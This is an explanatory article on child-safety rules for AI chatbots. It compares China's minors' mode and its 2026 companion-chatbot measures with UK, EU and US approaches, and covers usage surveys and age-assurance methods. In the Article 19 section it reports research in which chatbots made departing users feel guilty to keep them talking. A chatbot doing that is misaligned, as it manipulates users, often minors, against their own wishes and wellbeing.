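# China's minors' mode and Western child safety rules for AI chatbots

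## How minors use chatbots and what a law can regulate

Child safety rules for AI chatbots are laws and official codes that limit what a chatbot may do with a young user. China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the US states of California and New York have such rules. Most protect minors (people under 18), though some set a lower age limit, such as 13 or 16.

China built its chatbot rules on minors' mode, a restricted version of a phone, app or app store that limits time, content, functions and spending. Britain and the EU started from data protection and online platform laws, while California and New York wrote laws specifically for chatbots. The duties of a provider (the company that offers a chatbot to the public, whether or not it trained the model) therefore overlap only partly from one place to the next.

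### What minors do with chatbots

The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but many younger children use them. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Supreet Mann of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media describes an October survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, with the share rising from 36% at age 9 to 73% at age 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a higher figure for 9- to 12-year-olds, 58%, from an earlier survey in March. Use is unlikely to have fallen between the surveys. Some of the gap may be because the March survey also covered schoolwork, while the October write-up is about AI in children's free time.

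Chinese figures vary too, but two estimates both show that most schoolchildren have tried AI. 方, 吴 and 杨 (2026), of Beijing Normal University, put the share of minors who used AI in 2025 at 78.5% in *移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径*. The China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 pupils in seven regions that summer and found a lower share, just over 60%, according to *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (Zou, 2026).

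Minors use chatbots mostly for homework, but a sizeable minority also discuss their feelings or personal matters with them. When 方 (2026), in *未成年人用网“数字画像”与保护研究*, asked 8,394 Chinese pupils what they used AI for, 47% named homework, 27.9% making pictures or videos and 21.8% looking things up. More than 35% of the pupils in Zou's report chat with AI or share their feelings with it, and 46.4% said that when upset they would rather talk to an AI than to a person. In the United States, 37% of the young AI users in Common Sense Media's March survey had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that the AI understood them better than most people do. In France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half of 11- to 25-year-olds polled had raised intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI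 Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026).

Gallup ran the widest survey, questioning about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in November, in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Many respondents were adults, so the figures are only a rough guide to minors. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but most still had friends, since about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person.

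Nobody knows whether chatbots make children lonelier or lonely children use chatbots more. Gallup's researchers said their data cannot settle the question, and neither can the American data, in which 54% of children who use AI every day feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. A legal cap on daily use should help if chatbots make children lonelier, but if lonely children seek out chatbots, it takes away a comfort without making them less lonely.

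Some evidence also suggests that most young users are not dependent on chatbots. In the October survey, only 11% of American teenagers who use AI said they enjoy it "a lot", and Mann suggests that many treat it like a search engine or a word processor. In the March survey, 20% of young users said a month without AI would be hard, though the figure was 42% among daily users.

### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

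A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is one that a company designs or a person uses for a continuing emotional relationship. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or the Chinese app Doubao, will take on any task, including keeping the user company. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, makes a similar distinction between "companions" and "assistants" in *Talking to machines*, but warns that it is blurring because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like talk.

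The regulator's early 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 suggests how much the distinction between companions and assistants matters. Only 8% had ever used a companion, while 78% had used an assistant. Half of the assistant users, or about 39% of all the children surveyed, had used one for personal or social reasons. That is nearly five times the share who had used a companion.

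"Personal or social reasons" is a broad category that includes questions about physical health, but a narrower measure supports the same conclusion. Among children who had used either kind of chatbot, 17% did so to "hang out together" or chat about their interests. That is at least 13% of all the children in the survey, so some of them must have been using an assistant this way.

Estimates of companion use vary widely. The figure for Americans aged 13 to 17 in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) is about nine times the Australian one. The gap is likely due to what each survey counted as a companion, since the differences in country, age and date are probably too small to explain it.

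Legislators face the same problem, with larger consequences. If they define the regulated product by how its maker presents it, the law would reach the apps that 8% of Australian children have used but miss most of the intimate conversations, and a company could escape it by rewriting its advertising. They could instead define the product by its ability to remember past talks, keep up a personality and respond to emotion. Nearly every current chatbot can do these things, so drafters would have to write exceptions for customer service bots, homework tutors and video game characters, and lawyers will argue over the scope of each one. A definition based on how people actually use the product best fits the concern behind the law, but a provider can apply it only by examining conversations. Some laws avoid this choice by covering any online service that children are likely to use.

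### The points at which a law can act

Once a law covers a product, there are seven things it can regulate, and most of the laws combine several.

A law can regulate who may use a chatbot. Zou reports that China's education ministry, for instance, does not allow primary school pupils to use open-ended generative AI on their own for assignments. Such rules are simple to write, but the American 9-year-olds suggest that children can easily get around them. Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, so a check at registration misses some users.

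A law can also restrict the model's output, for example by banning instructions for self-harm in chats with minors. Companies already filter such material, but the filters have gaps. Of the young American chatbot users, 17% said that a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for someone their age.

Content rules apply to individual messages, but a relationship can develop through harmless messages that break no rule, such as "I missed you today." Some legislators therefore regulate the relationships a chatbot may simulate, for example by forbidding it to play a minor's girlfriend or boyfriend. These rules are harder to enforce because an inspector has to read a long stretch of conversation and judge what kind of relationship the chatbot is simulating.

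A law could also regulate the length of a session by requiring a chatbot to suggest a break, or stop, after an hour. American children who had used AI on the day before the October survey spent about an hour with it, so a limit of that length would affect many of them. It would apply whether a child was studying algebra or flirting with the chatbot.

Legislators can decide what guardians see (parents or other adults with legal responsibility for the child). For example, a law might require a provider to alert a parent when a child talks about suicide. One argument for such rules is that only 33% of the American children who had come across something unsuitable on a chatbot told a trusted adult. An argument against them is that some children turn to a chatbot because they cannot talk at home. In the European survey, 61% said it was easy to discuss such matters with their parents, while the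 other 39% did not say so.

A law might also bar the provider from using a minor's messages to train its models or choose advertisements. Of the Australian children who had used a chatbot, 32% had given it personal or potentially sensitive information.

Lastly, someone has to check that the provider follows the rules. A law can require a yearly outside audit, let a regulator demand documents and levy fines, or let families sue. If it does none of these, regulators and families have to take the company's word that it complies.

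### Age assurance

A rule that applies only to minors works only if the provider can tell who is a minor. The alternative is to give every user the restricted version, which avoids age checks but denies adults things they may lawfully have. Age assurance means finding out whether a user is a minor. The Australian government ran a trial of more than 60 age assurance products from 48 vendors. Its *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* sorts the technical methods into three kinds: verification against documents, estimation from physical features, and inference from existing data. Self-declaration is older and far cheaper.

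| Method | How it works | Typical error | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types a birth date or ticks a box | Children lie | Almost none |
| Verification | The user shows a passport, identity card or similar record | Minors borrow an adult's document or account; adults without papers fail | A company learns the user's name and exact birth date, and may keep them |
| Estimation from the body | Software guesses an age from a face or from hand movements | Wrong by a year or two, which matters most near the age limit | The user hands over an image or recording of their body |
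| Inference from data | Software guesses an age from account history, habits or writing | Misjudges adults who write like teenagers, and has little to go on with a new user | The provider analyses what the user does, perhaps including private conversations |

Guesses from faces and guesses from behaviour both count as age estimation in the wide sense, because neither involves a document.

The best public figures on error are for software that estimates age from faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial products and publishes their mean absolute error, the average difference between a person's estimated and actual age. In October 2024 the leading product for ages 13 to 16, made by Yoti, was off by 1.88 years on average, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. With an error of that size, the software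 can classify a 17-year-old as an adult or a 19-year-old as a minor. It also had a false positive rate of 0.083 for children aged 8 to 12, meaning that it judged about one in twelve of them to be older than they were and would have let them in.

Companies can let fewer minors through by raising the age that users must appear to be. Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* describes a test called Challenge 25, in which the software has to flag people close to 17 for a further check and passes only those who look at least 25. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the best algorithm in NIST's May 2025 results wrongly passed only 1.7% of the young people, give or take a percentage point. But most adults between 18 and 24 will also look too young and have to produce a document.

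*Part A* of the report on Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial concludes that age assurance can be "private, robust and effective". John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, called the report marketing for the industry. His *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* argues that age estimation is highly error-prone between 15 and 18 and that those errors will create demand for identity checks. The NIST figures support his claim about the errors. Software can distinguish a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old well enough, but enforcing an age limit of 18 requires distinguishing 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds.

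The privacy of an age check depends as much on what data the company keeps as on the method it uses. The trial's evaluators found that some vendors were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* quotes their warning that this could lead to "unnecessary and disproportionate collection and retention of data".

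方 and colleagues write that most Chinese platforms still rely on self-declared age and a phone number, which minors get around with guest access, second accounts and borrowed devices. A headmaster in rural Hunan told Zou that many pupils use AI tools on their grandparents' phones because their parents work away in the cities. Even a better method, such as an identity check, would miss these pupils because the phone's owner is an adult.

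### The UN Convention and "best interests"

Much of the vocabulary of child protection law comes from the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The treaty defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets adulthood earlier. Article 3 requires the best interests of the child to be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The word "a" leaves room for other primary considerations, such as an adult's freedom of speech, to be weighed alongside it.

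The Convention binds China, which ratified it in 1992, and the United Kingdom, which ratified it in 1991. The United States signed it in 1995 but is the only United Nations member that has not ratified it, so it is not bound. The European Union is not a party, but all 27 of its member states are, and Article 24 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats the best-interests rule. The Convention places duties on states, so a chatbot company has to weigh a child's best interests only where domestic law requires it, as the UK does through its Children's Code, a statutory code on children's data.

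The tightest restriction is not always in a child's best interests. The Convention also gives children rights to privacy, to information and to a say in matters that affect them. 方 and colleagues cite the Chinese legal scholar 苑宁宁, who reads the Convention as giving minors rights to development and participation as well as protection, so that platforms have to balance preventing risk against providing opportunity. These aims can conflict in a single message. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot whether a parent's treatment of her is abuse needs protection, but an automatic alert to that parent could put her in more danger.

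## China's minors' mode for phones, apps and app stores

Minors' mode began in 2019, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, guided short-video platforms in launching an "anti-addiction system" that limited how long and at what hours young users could watch. Social networks, news apps and film sites later added their own versions. According to 方 and colleagues, each app's system ran separately, so a child who had used up the time in one app could move on to another.

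Online games came under stricter time limits. From November 2019 minors could play for 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 in the evening, on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This reduced permitted play in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three. Games also have stricter identity checks. Liu Xiaochun, who teaches law at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains in *从限制到调控* (2025) that players must give an identity card number, which most other apps do not require.

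Even so, minors could borrow an adult's identity, and some people rented theirs out. *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022), by a Chinese media group's compliance institute (南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院), tested 20 mobile games. All 20 had tightened their protections for minors, but players could get round many of these with a rented or bought account. Only *Minecraft* had a separate children's mode with clearly different content. Some companies had stopped registering minors altogether, and the testers asked whether that went too far.

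The Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since January 2024, made minors' mode a legal requirement. Companies must also change features that may cause addiction and publish a yearly report on their anti-addiction work, according to a government briefing republished by the Zhengzhou city government. Game, streaming, video and social media companies must cap how much minors of different ages can spend per purchase and per day. Liu adds that companies may not use automated decision-making to target advertising at minors. In 2025, Liu wrote that most AI apps, in China and abroad, still had no special protection for minors. Since July 2026, China has also required companion chatbots to have a minors' mode.

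The Regulations did not address the separate timers in each app. In November 2024 the CAC issued guidelines for a single mode covering the phone, its apps and its app store. In April 2025 a national standards committee issued technical requirements that regulators and outside assessors can use to check products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The phone-wide mode launched at the end of that month. Honor, OPPO, Vivo and Xiaomi published user manuals for it, as did Douyin (the Chinese TikTok), WeChat, Tencent Video and Weibo, according to MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025). Digital Policy Alert also records that the standards committee published a draft national standard on the same subject in July.

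### How the phone, the apps and the store switch together

The system works through the phone. In outline:

1. A guardian opens minors' mode from a prominent place on the phone, sets a password and chooses the child's age range.
2. The operating system signals to the apps that the mode is on. On Huawei phones an app can listen for this signal from the moment it starts, and can also ask the system directly, according to the company's developer guide, *应用内开启/关闭系统未成年人模式*.
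3. Each app that supports the mode replaces its normal content with the version for minors. Huawei tells developers to consider stopping anything that is playing in the background, since a child could otherwise go on listening to it.
4. The app store sorts apps by age and restricts what the child can install or buy.
5. The phone keeps one count of time for all apps and shuts them when the day's allowance runs out or the night hours begin.
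6. To leave the mode, the guardian enters the password on the phone, and the apps and the store go back to normal.

The settings can sync to the child's other devices on the same account. Some phones also let parents choose apps and hours remotely. Apps that a parent puts on an "always allowed" list keep working after the time limit is reached.

All this depends on both the phone and the app supporting the mode. 方 and colleagues single out the iPhone as lacking any real control over content. People can also open a chatbot as a web page, which they usually can't do with a game. Honor's manual for parents, *荣耀智能终端未成年人保护指南*, describes separate controls for apps and for the company's browser, so a parent who blocks a chatbot's app may have to block its website as well.

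### Age bands and time limits

The 2024 guidelines divide minors into five age bands: under 3, 3 to 7, 8 to 11, 12 to 15, and 16 to 17. For the youngest, apps should recommend audio, to keep them away from screens. For those aged 3 to 7, the emphasis is on early learning and developing interests (Jiang, 2024, *Regulator issues guideline to create a safer online world for minors*). The recommended daily time also depends on age, according to the CAC's published answers on the guidelines, carried by the state news agency 新华社 (2024). Children in every band can still search all the content the app has approved for minors.

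The default time limit is between one and two hours a day for most internet services, and the phone should not be used between 10 pm and 6 am, according to the *Straits Times* article *Curbing Social Media Usage Among Children: Views from Asia*. An entry in Digital Policy Alert separates users under 16 from 16- and 17-year-olds, which suggests that the limit is one hour for the younger group and two for the older. Some articles, including Li's *Why does China want kids to spend less time on their phones?* (2023), give a limit of 40 minutes for children under 8, but that number comes from an August 2023 draft. Douyin has its own 40-minute limit for users under 14. The phone also prompts users to take a break every 30 minutes, according to *China's "Minor Mode"* (2025), an assessment by ITIF, an American technology policy institute.

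Guardians can extend the daily time limit, change the night hours, allow particular content or turn the mode off. A child needs the guardian's password to make these changes. In its answers, the CAC describes the time limits as recommended defaults and says that the restrictions are neither uniform nor compulsory.

Emergency and educational services do not count towards the daily time limit. This rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because a child can use the same app for homework and companionship. If the phone treats the app as educational, companionship is also exempt from the limit; otherwise, homework counts towards it.

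The legal force of these texts varies a good deal:

| Text | Main content | Status | What a guardian can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 gaming limits | One hour, 8 to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays | Binding on games companies | Nothing |
| 2024 Regulations | Duty to offer minors' mode, limit spending and report each year | Binding on companies | Whether the child uses the mode |
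| November 2024 guidelines | One mode for phone, apps and store; default hours; age bands | Guidance | All the default settings |
| April 2025 technical requirements | How to build and link the mode | Guidance that assessors can use | Does not apply |
| September 2026 draft rules | Compulsory mode under 16 for many services | Draft | Could no longer choose the ordinary version for a child under 16 |

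ITIF liked how much the 2024 design left to parents, and considered it less restrictive in some ways than the social media bans of several democracies. It proposed that American phones have a similar optional "trustworthy child flag", which would signal to apps and websites that they should treat the user as a child.

### Information that may affect minors

Companies need to know what the content filter should keep out. Chinese law has a category for information that "may affect" minors' physical and mental health, and the 2024 Regulations bar companies from putting such material on the first screen of their home page, in pop-ups or in lists of trending searches. The category was broad, and companies had to work out for themselves what fell into it.

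In January 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued measures to classify this information. According to 方 and colleagues, the measures set out its types and the forms they take, including improper use of children's images and misuse of their personal information. They also strengthen the duty to warn users and call for precautions against the risks that generative AI and recommendation algorithms may create in spreading such content. 方 and colleagues see this as a move from removing harmful material after it appears to preventing it.

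A chatbot provider would have trouble applying the older rules on placement, since a conversation has no trending list and hardly any front page. The provider would have to decide whether an answer belongs to the category, and then warn the child, soften the answer or refuse. Liu points out that a platform can review a public video before or after it goes up, whereas a chatbot composes each reply on the spot in a private exchange. The provider therefore has to do most of this work earlier, when it designs and tests the system.

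The filters in minors' mode have let through illegal and harmful content. In December 2024 the CAC published a batch of cases it had punished, and the violations included showing such content inside the mode, according to *China TMT* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird.

The filter also has political purposes. ITIF notes that age-appropriate content in the mode should "promote core socialist values" and "cultivate minors' patriotism", and that the mode adds to China's general censorship. When the 2023 draft came out, some critics told Li they saw it as a way to limit young people's access to information. Parents in China cannot get the link between phone and app without this filter, but a Western legislator could copy the link without copying the list of what it blocks.

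### How many families use it

In the 2025 survey that 方 and colleagues analyse, 48.3% of Chinese minors had never used minors' mode or did not know of it, 23.9% used it always or often, and the rest used it now and then. Among parents, 27% often turned it on for their child. The phone-wide version was new that year, so its use may have grown since. But apps had offered their own versions for six years by then, and most families did not use these regularly either.

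Fang and colleagues attribute much of this to the content. Chinese minors go online mainly for entertainment and social contact: 70.3% watch short videos, 65.6% play games and 53.5% chat. But the mode offers a lot of popular science and classroom teaching, and often disables chat and social functions. Companies have little reason to improve it because they have not found a way to make steady money from products for minors. Liu compares many of these modes to a vase that a company puts out for show.

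Many minors are unaware of other protections too. In the same survey, 45.3% of minors knew nothing about the limits on spending, while 30.5% found them very effective, 17.5% found them partly effective and 5.2% said they could get round them.

Minors spend fairly little time online, with 86% reporting three hours a day or less. 方 and colleagues count this as a success for the mode, but fewer than a quarter of minors use it regularly, so it can explain only a small part of the result. School, homework and parents who take the phone away probably explain more.

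### Whether the gaming limits work

Games are a better test of firm limits because parents cannot waive the limits and companies check identity numbers. The most careful study is David Zendle and colleagues' *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). It tested the 2019 limits because its data predate the stricter ones of 2021.

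The researchers obtained records of 7.04 billion hours of play on Chinese accounts from the games technology company Unity, covering the months before and after the limits took effect. They defined heavy play as using an account for at least four hours a day, six days a week. Heavy play was 1.14 times as likely on an account in any given week after the limits took effect, although the limits were meant to make it rarer. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore anything smaller than a doubling, so they treated this as no meaningful change.

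The study's data did not include the players' ages, which is a serious weakness. Adults could play as long as they liked, so if most of the heavy players were adults, a real fall among minors might not have shown up in the total. The study is good evidence that the 2019 limits did not reduce heavy gaming overall, but weaker evidence about their effect on children.

The games company Tencent's figure for minors alone suggests the opposite. In 2024, minors accounted for just 0.2% of playing time in its domestic games, the lowest share since its records began. 方 and colleagues take this as a sign that compulsory limits work. But Tencent can count only the minors it has identified, and a 14-year-old playing on a grandmother's account would be counted as an adult. The figure therefore shows that known minors play very little, but not how many children play as adults.

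Among minors asked in the 2025 survey, 54.7% said the gaming limits worked and that they now played much less or took more care over spending. Another 22% said the limits did not work and that they knew many ways round them. Excluding the rest, who did not play or had never thought about it, about seven in ten thought the limits worked. Children may not tell a survey the truth about breaking rules, so the share who get round the limits could well be higher.

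These results can all be true. The limits may have reduced play among the majority of children, who were never very determined, while the keenest players switched to another account. If so, the policy had the least effect on the children the government was particularly worried about.

A chatbot would probably be easier for a child to access than a game. To play after 9 pm, a child needs an adult's identity number or a rented account, but a child can use a parent's phone to sign up for a chatbot that asks only for a phone number.

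### Restricting or adapting

Liu attributes the low use of minors' mode to its design. The mode separates minors from other users and restricts their hours, the videos they can watch, and their ability to post or chat, which gives them a reason to hide their age. When they do, companies do not know who they are or what they would like, and so offer only a small selection of safe material. This makes the mode even duller, and more minors leave.

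According to Liu, data protection law makes matters worse. Chinese law treats children's personal information as sensitive, and a company needs a guardian's consent to process it. But to find the minors among its users, the company has to analyse people's behaviour before it knows whose guardian to ask. A company that does nothing avoids this problem, but a regulator may later ask why it failed to protect children.

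Liu proposes adapting the service to each child, and expects this to work best in chatbots. Conversation reveals a lot about a user, so a chatbot could estimate age more accurately than a video app can. It could then leave out certain search results, warn the child about a particular risk or suggest something better, without moving the child into a visibly different mode. Age bands would matter less, since two 13-year-olds may need quite different protection. Parents would get a summary of their child's chatbot use but not the conversations, and could change the settings by telling the chatbot what they wanted.

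To make this lawful, Liu wants to exempt analysis from the consent rule if it is used only to identify and protect minors, with strict controls against other uses. Liu also asks regulators to tolerate some mistakes while companies experiment. 方 and colleagues propose a similar plan, in which children who make good use of educational material would gradually gain access to more functions.

This approach faces strong objections. To find the minors, the provider would have to analyse everyone's private conversations, including those of adults. An inspector can easily check whether a phone locks at 10 pm, but would struggle to check whether a chatbot has adapted well to millions of different children. Companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would decide when a child has had enough while profiting from the child's return. Liu argues that they would adopt the approach willingly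 because a better experience keeps young users coming back, but that repeated use is what worries people about companion chatbots.

Firm limits avoid some of these difficulties. A fixed hour is easy to understand and requires knowing only the child's age. It also protects children whose parents never open the settings, a large group according to the survey figures. Supporters cite child development as well. The legal scholar 支振锋 told the state broadcaster 央视新闻 in *视频丨未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网* (2026) that adolescents who turn to virtual companions may lose the chance to learn empathy, negotiation and how to handle conflict. This is a better argument for banning certain relationships than for limiting hours, because a child can form an attachment in 40 minutes a day.

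Draft State Council rules would let companies offer games, video, livestreams and social networking to under-16s only through minors' mode. The same would apply to AI services that "may affect minors' cognition". The CAC published the draft, *国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定（征求意见稿）* (2026), on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 17 October. The scholar 苑宁宁 told 央视新闻 that until now families had mostly decided for themselves whether to use the mode. Under the draft, a company that recognises a young user would have to switch the child to minors' mode. Users wrongly put in the mode could appeal.

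The content filter would also become stricter. Inside the mode, companies could no longer show any information that may affect minors' health. The January 2026 classification now mainly governs how prominently such information appears and what warnings it carries, but it would then determine what a child cannot see at all.

Companies would also have to register their minors' modes with the authorities, and could lose their licence for serious violations. Regulators would test the mode on a new phone before approving the phone for use on the network, according to *莫让"手机式童年"遮住成长的阳光* (赵静, 2026), a commentary for the state broadcaster. Despite the criticism of the present mode, Liu welcomed the register because regulators would finally learn what companies have built.

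Making the mode compulsory still depends on identifying which users are children. The draft lists several ways to do this: identity documents, the national digital identity service, face checks that store no image, and analysis of behaviour. Liu proposed something close to behaviour analysis as a replacement for the mode, whereas the draft would use it to put children into the mode. Australia's experience suggests this will be hard. Half a year after its ban on social media for under-16s began, about 85% of them were still getting round it, according to research cited in the state broadcaster's *"手机上的童年"成全球性问题，该如何解决？* (2026). China has stronger identity checks than Australia, but many Chinese children use a grandparent's phone.

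Read broadly, the draft's wording on AI would require every general-purpose chatbot in China to have a minors' mode for users under 16. The phrase "may affect cognition" clearly covers a companion that shapes how a 13-year-old thinks about love, but it also covers any chatbot that teaches algebra.

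## China's rules for generative AI and companion chatbots

Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Measures) have applied to every chatbot offered to the public in mainland China. Companion chatbots have also had to follow a second, much stricter set of rules since July 2026. The law therefore protects a teenager better if her chatbot counts as a companion.

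### What the 2023 Measures ask for minors

The 2023 Measures cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public. They exclude research and tools not offered to the public, according to the official answers to reporters, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Article 4 protects users of every age by banning content such as pornography, violence and calls for subversion, and by forbidding harm to other people's physical or mental health.

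Article 10 requires providers to take effective measures to prevent over-reliance and addiction among minors. It does not define over-reliance, set a time limit or require an age check. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) call the duty vague and note that no enforcement followed.

### Which services the 2026 Measures cover

The CAC and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services (the 2026 Measures) on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has published all 32 articles in Japanese, in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

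Article 2 applies the rules to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide "continuing" emotional interaction. This includes care, companionship and emotional support through text, pictures, sound or video. The rules do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

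In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) treat the word "continuing" as deciding which services the rules cover. On their reading, the rules cover a character that keeps someone company for months, but not a customer service bot that calms an angry shopper once.

### Content and emotional dependence (Articles 8, 10 and 19)

Article 8 repeats the bans on political and criminal content found across Chinese internet law and adds several aimed at companion chatbots. Providers may not generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. They also may not generate content for minors that could lead them to copy dangerous acts, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits.

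The ban for minors goes further than the 2024 Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, which let a company show such material after a prominent warning unless the service is specifically for minors. An ordinary chatbot could therefore describe a dangerous stunt to a 14-year-old after a warning, but a companion chatbot could not describe it at all if the child might copy it.

Article 8 also forbids providers from pandering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. These elements appear in one clause, and it is unclear whether a regulator must prove all of them. If it must, the ban would be very hard to enforce, because the evidence on whether chatbots cause loneliness is unsettled. If any one element is enough, a provider might break the law by offering a chatbot that is merely warm.

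Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, sees this vagueness as the main difficulty. Zhang told 冯 (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, that there is no measurable standard for when a service induces addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in.

Under Article 10, a service may not have the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. Few companies would put such a goal in writing, so an inspector would have to infer it from other evidence, such as staff targets for how many minutes people use the service. The article also requires providers to be able to warn users about over-dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University sees building social values into design in this way as typical of the Chinese approach.

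Article 19 is much easier to check, because an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot and see whether it tries to keep the conversation going. When a user asks to leave by a button, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the exchange. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview in Legal Affairs Reference, Xin cites foreign research in which chatbots made departing users feel guilty to keep them talking.

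### Registration and crises (Articles 12 and 13)

Providers must require users to register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Unlike ChatGPT, a companion app therefore cannot let people chat without an account.

If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage the person to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

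If a 15-year-old writes that she wants to die because her father beats her, and he is the only contact on her account, Article 13 requires the provider to contact him. It makes no exception for a guardian who causes the distress. The provider can contact someone else only if she has named another adult. Children who know that the app may alert their parents may also stop confiding in it, including some whose parents would have helped.

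### The ban on virtual partners and relatives (Article 14)

Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner, virtual relative or other "virtual intimate relationship", even with a parent's consent. For other companion services, only minors under 14 need a guardian's consent.

Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, gives a reason for such limits in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026). Yao says adolescents should learn from real people to accept disagreement, refusal and uncertainty, and that a virtual partner that adapts to their needs gives them false expectations of relationships.

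The same article describes a boy who began chatting with AI before he started school. He lost interest in playing outside, and once became angry when another parent warned him away from the edge of some steps. His mother blamed the AI for always agreeing with him. One family's account is weak evidence, but it shows a gap in the ban. The boy treated the AI as a good friend, and a virtual friend is neither a partner nor a relative. Unless regulators decide that a close friendship is an "intimate relationship", Article 14 allows the friendship if his mother consents.

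Removing romantic characters from the menu is not enough, because minors can also change a character's role as they talk. A 16-year-old might ask a history tutor character to pretend to be her boyfriend, and the provider would then have to notice and refuse.

Article 14 requires a minors' mode with reminders of reality and optional time limits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. The overview does not have to include transcripts, so a child can keep some privacy.

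The provider must also take effective measures to recognise minors while protecting their privacy. When it recognises one, it must switch the account to minors' mode or take another measure allowed by state rules, and it must offer an appeal. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, says that a provider must check again if a user who passed an age check as an adult behaves like a child.

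### Chat data and reminders (Articles 16 to 18)

Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chats. Providers may not pass chats to third parties without explicit consent or a legal exception. Training a model on sensitive personal information from chats requires separate consent, meaning consent to that specific use, unless another law provides otherwise.

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. For older users, only certain kinds of information are sensitive, including health, religion, biometric data and location. A provider therefore needs separate consent to train on a 15-year-old's account of her depression, but may not need it to train on her account of a quarrel with a friend. It would still need ordinary consent or another legal basis for the latter.

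Article 17 repeats the existing rule that providers need a guardian's consent to handle the data of children under 14. It also requires providers to audit how they handle minors' data.

Article 18 requires providers to make clear that the user is talking to an AI. Providers must repeat this in a pop-up or another prominent form if a user shows signs of dependence. They must also remind every user to watch the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* both present the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but Article 18 does not limit it to them.

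The reminder probably has little effect on most minors, since average daily use in the American survey was well under two hours. Users who reach two hours can dismiss the message and continue.

### Assessments, app stores and fines (Articles 22 to 30)

When a provider of any size launches a companion service or adds a companion feature, it must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. Major technical changes, serious safety risks, and reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users also trigger an assessment.

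Article 23 requires providers to assess their handling of training data, response to crises, complaints, protections for minors, and the number, ages and usage time of their users. These figures could help a regulator judge whether a service encourages dependence. Provincial regulators review the reports each year and can inspect a company on site. The Measures do not require anyone to publish the reports, so parents and researchers cannot use them to compare apps.

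App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings. If the app breaks the rules, they must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. This could be the strongest tool in the Measures, because many small developers reach users through a few app stores. The requirement does not cover companions that people open as web pages.

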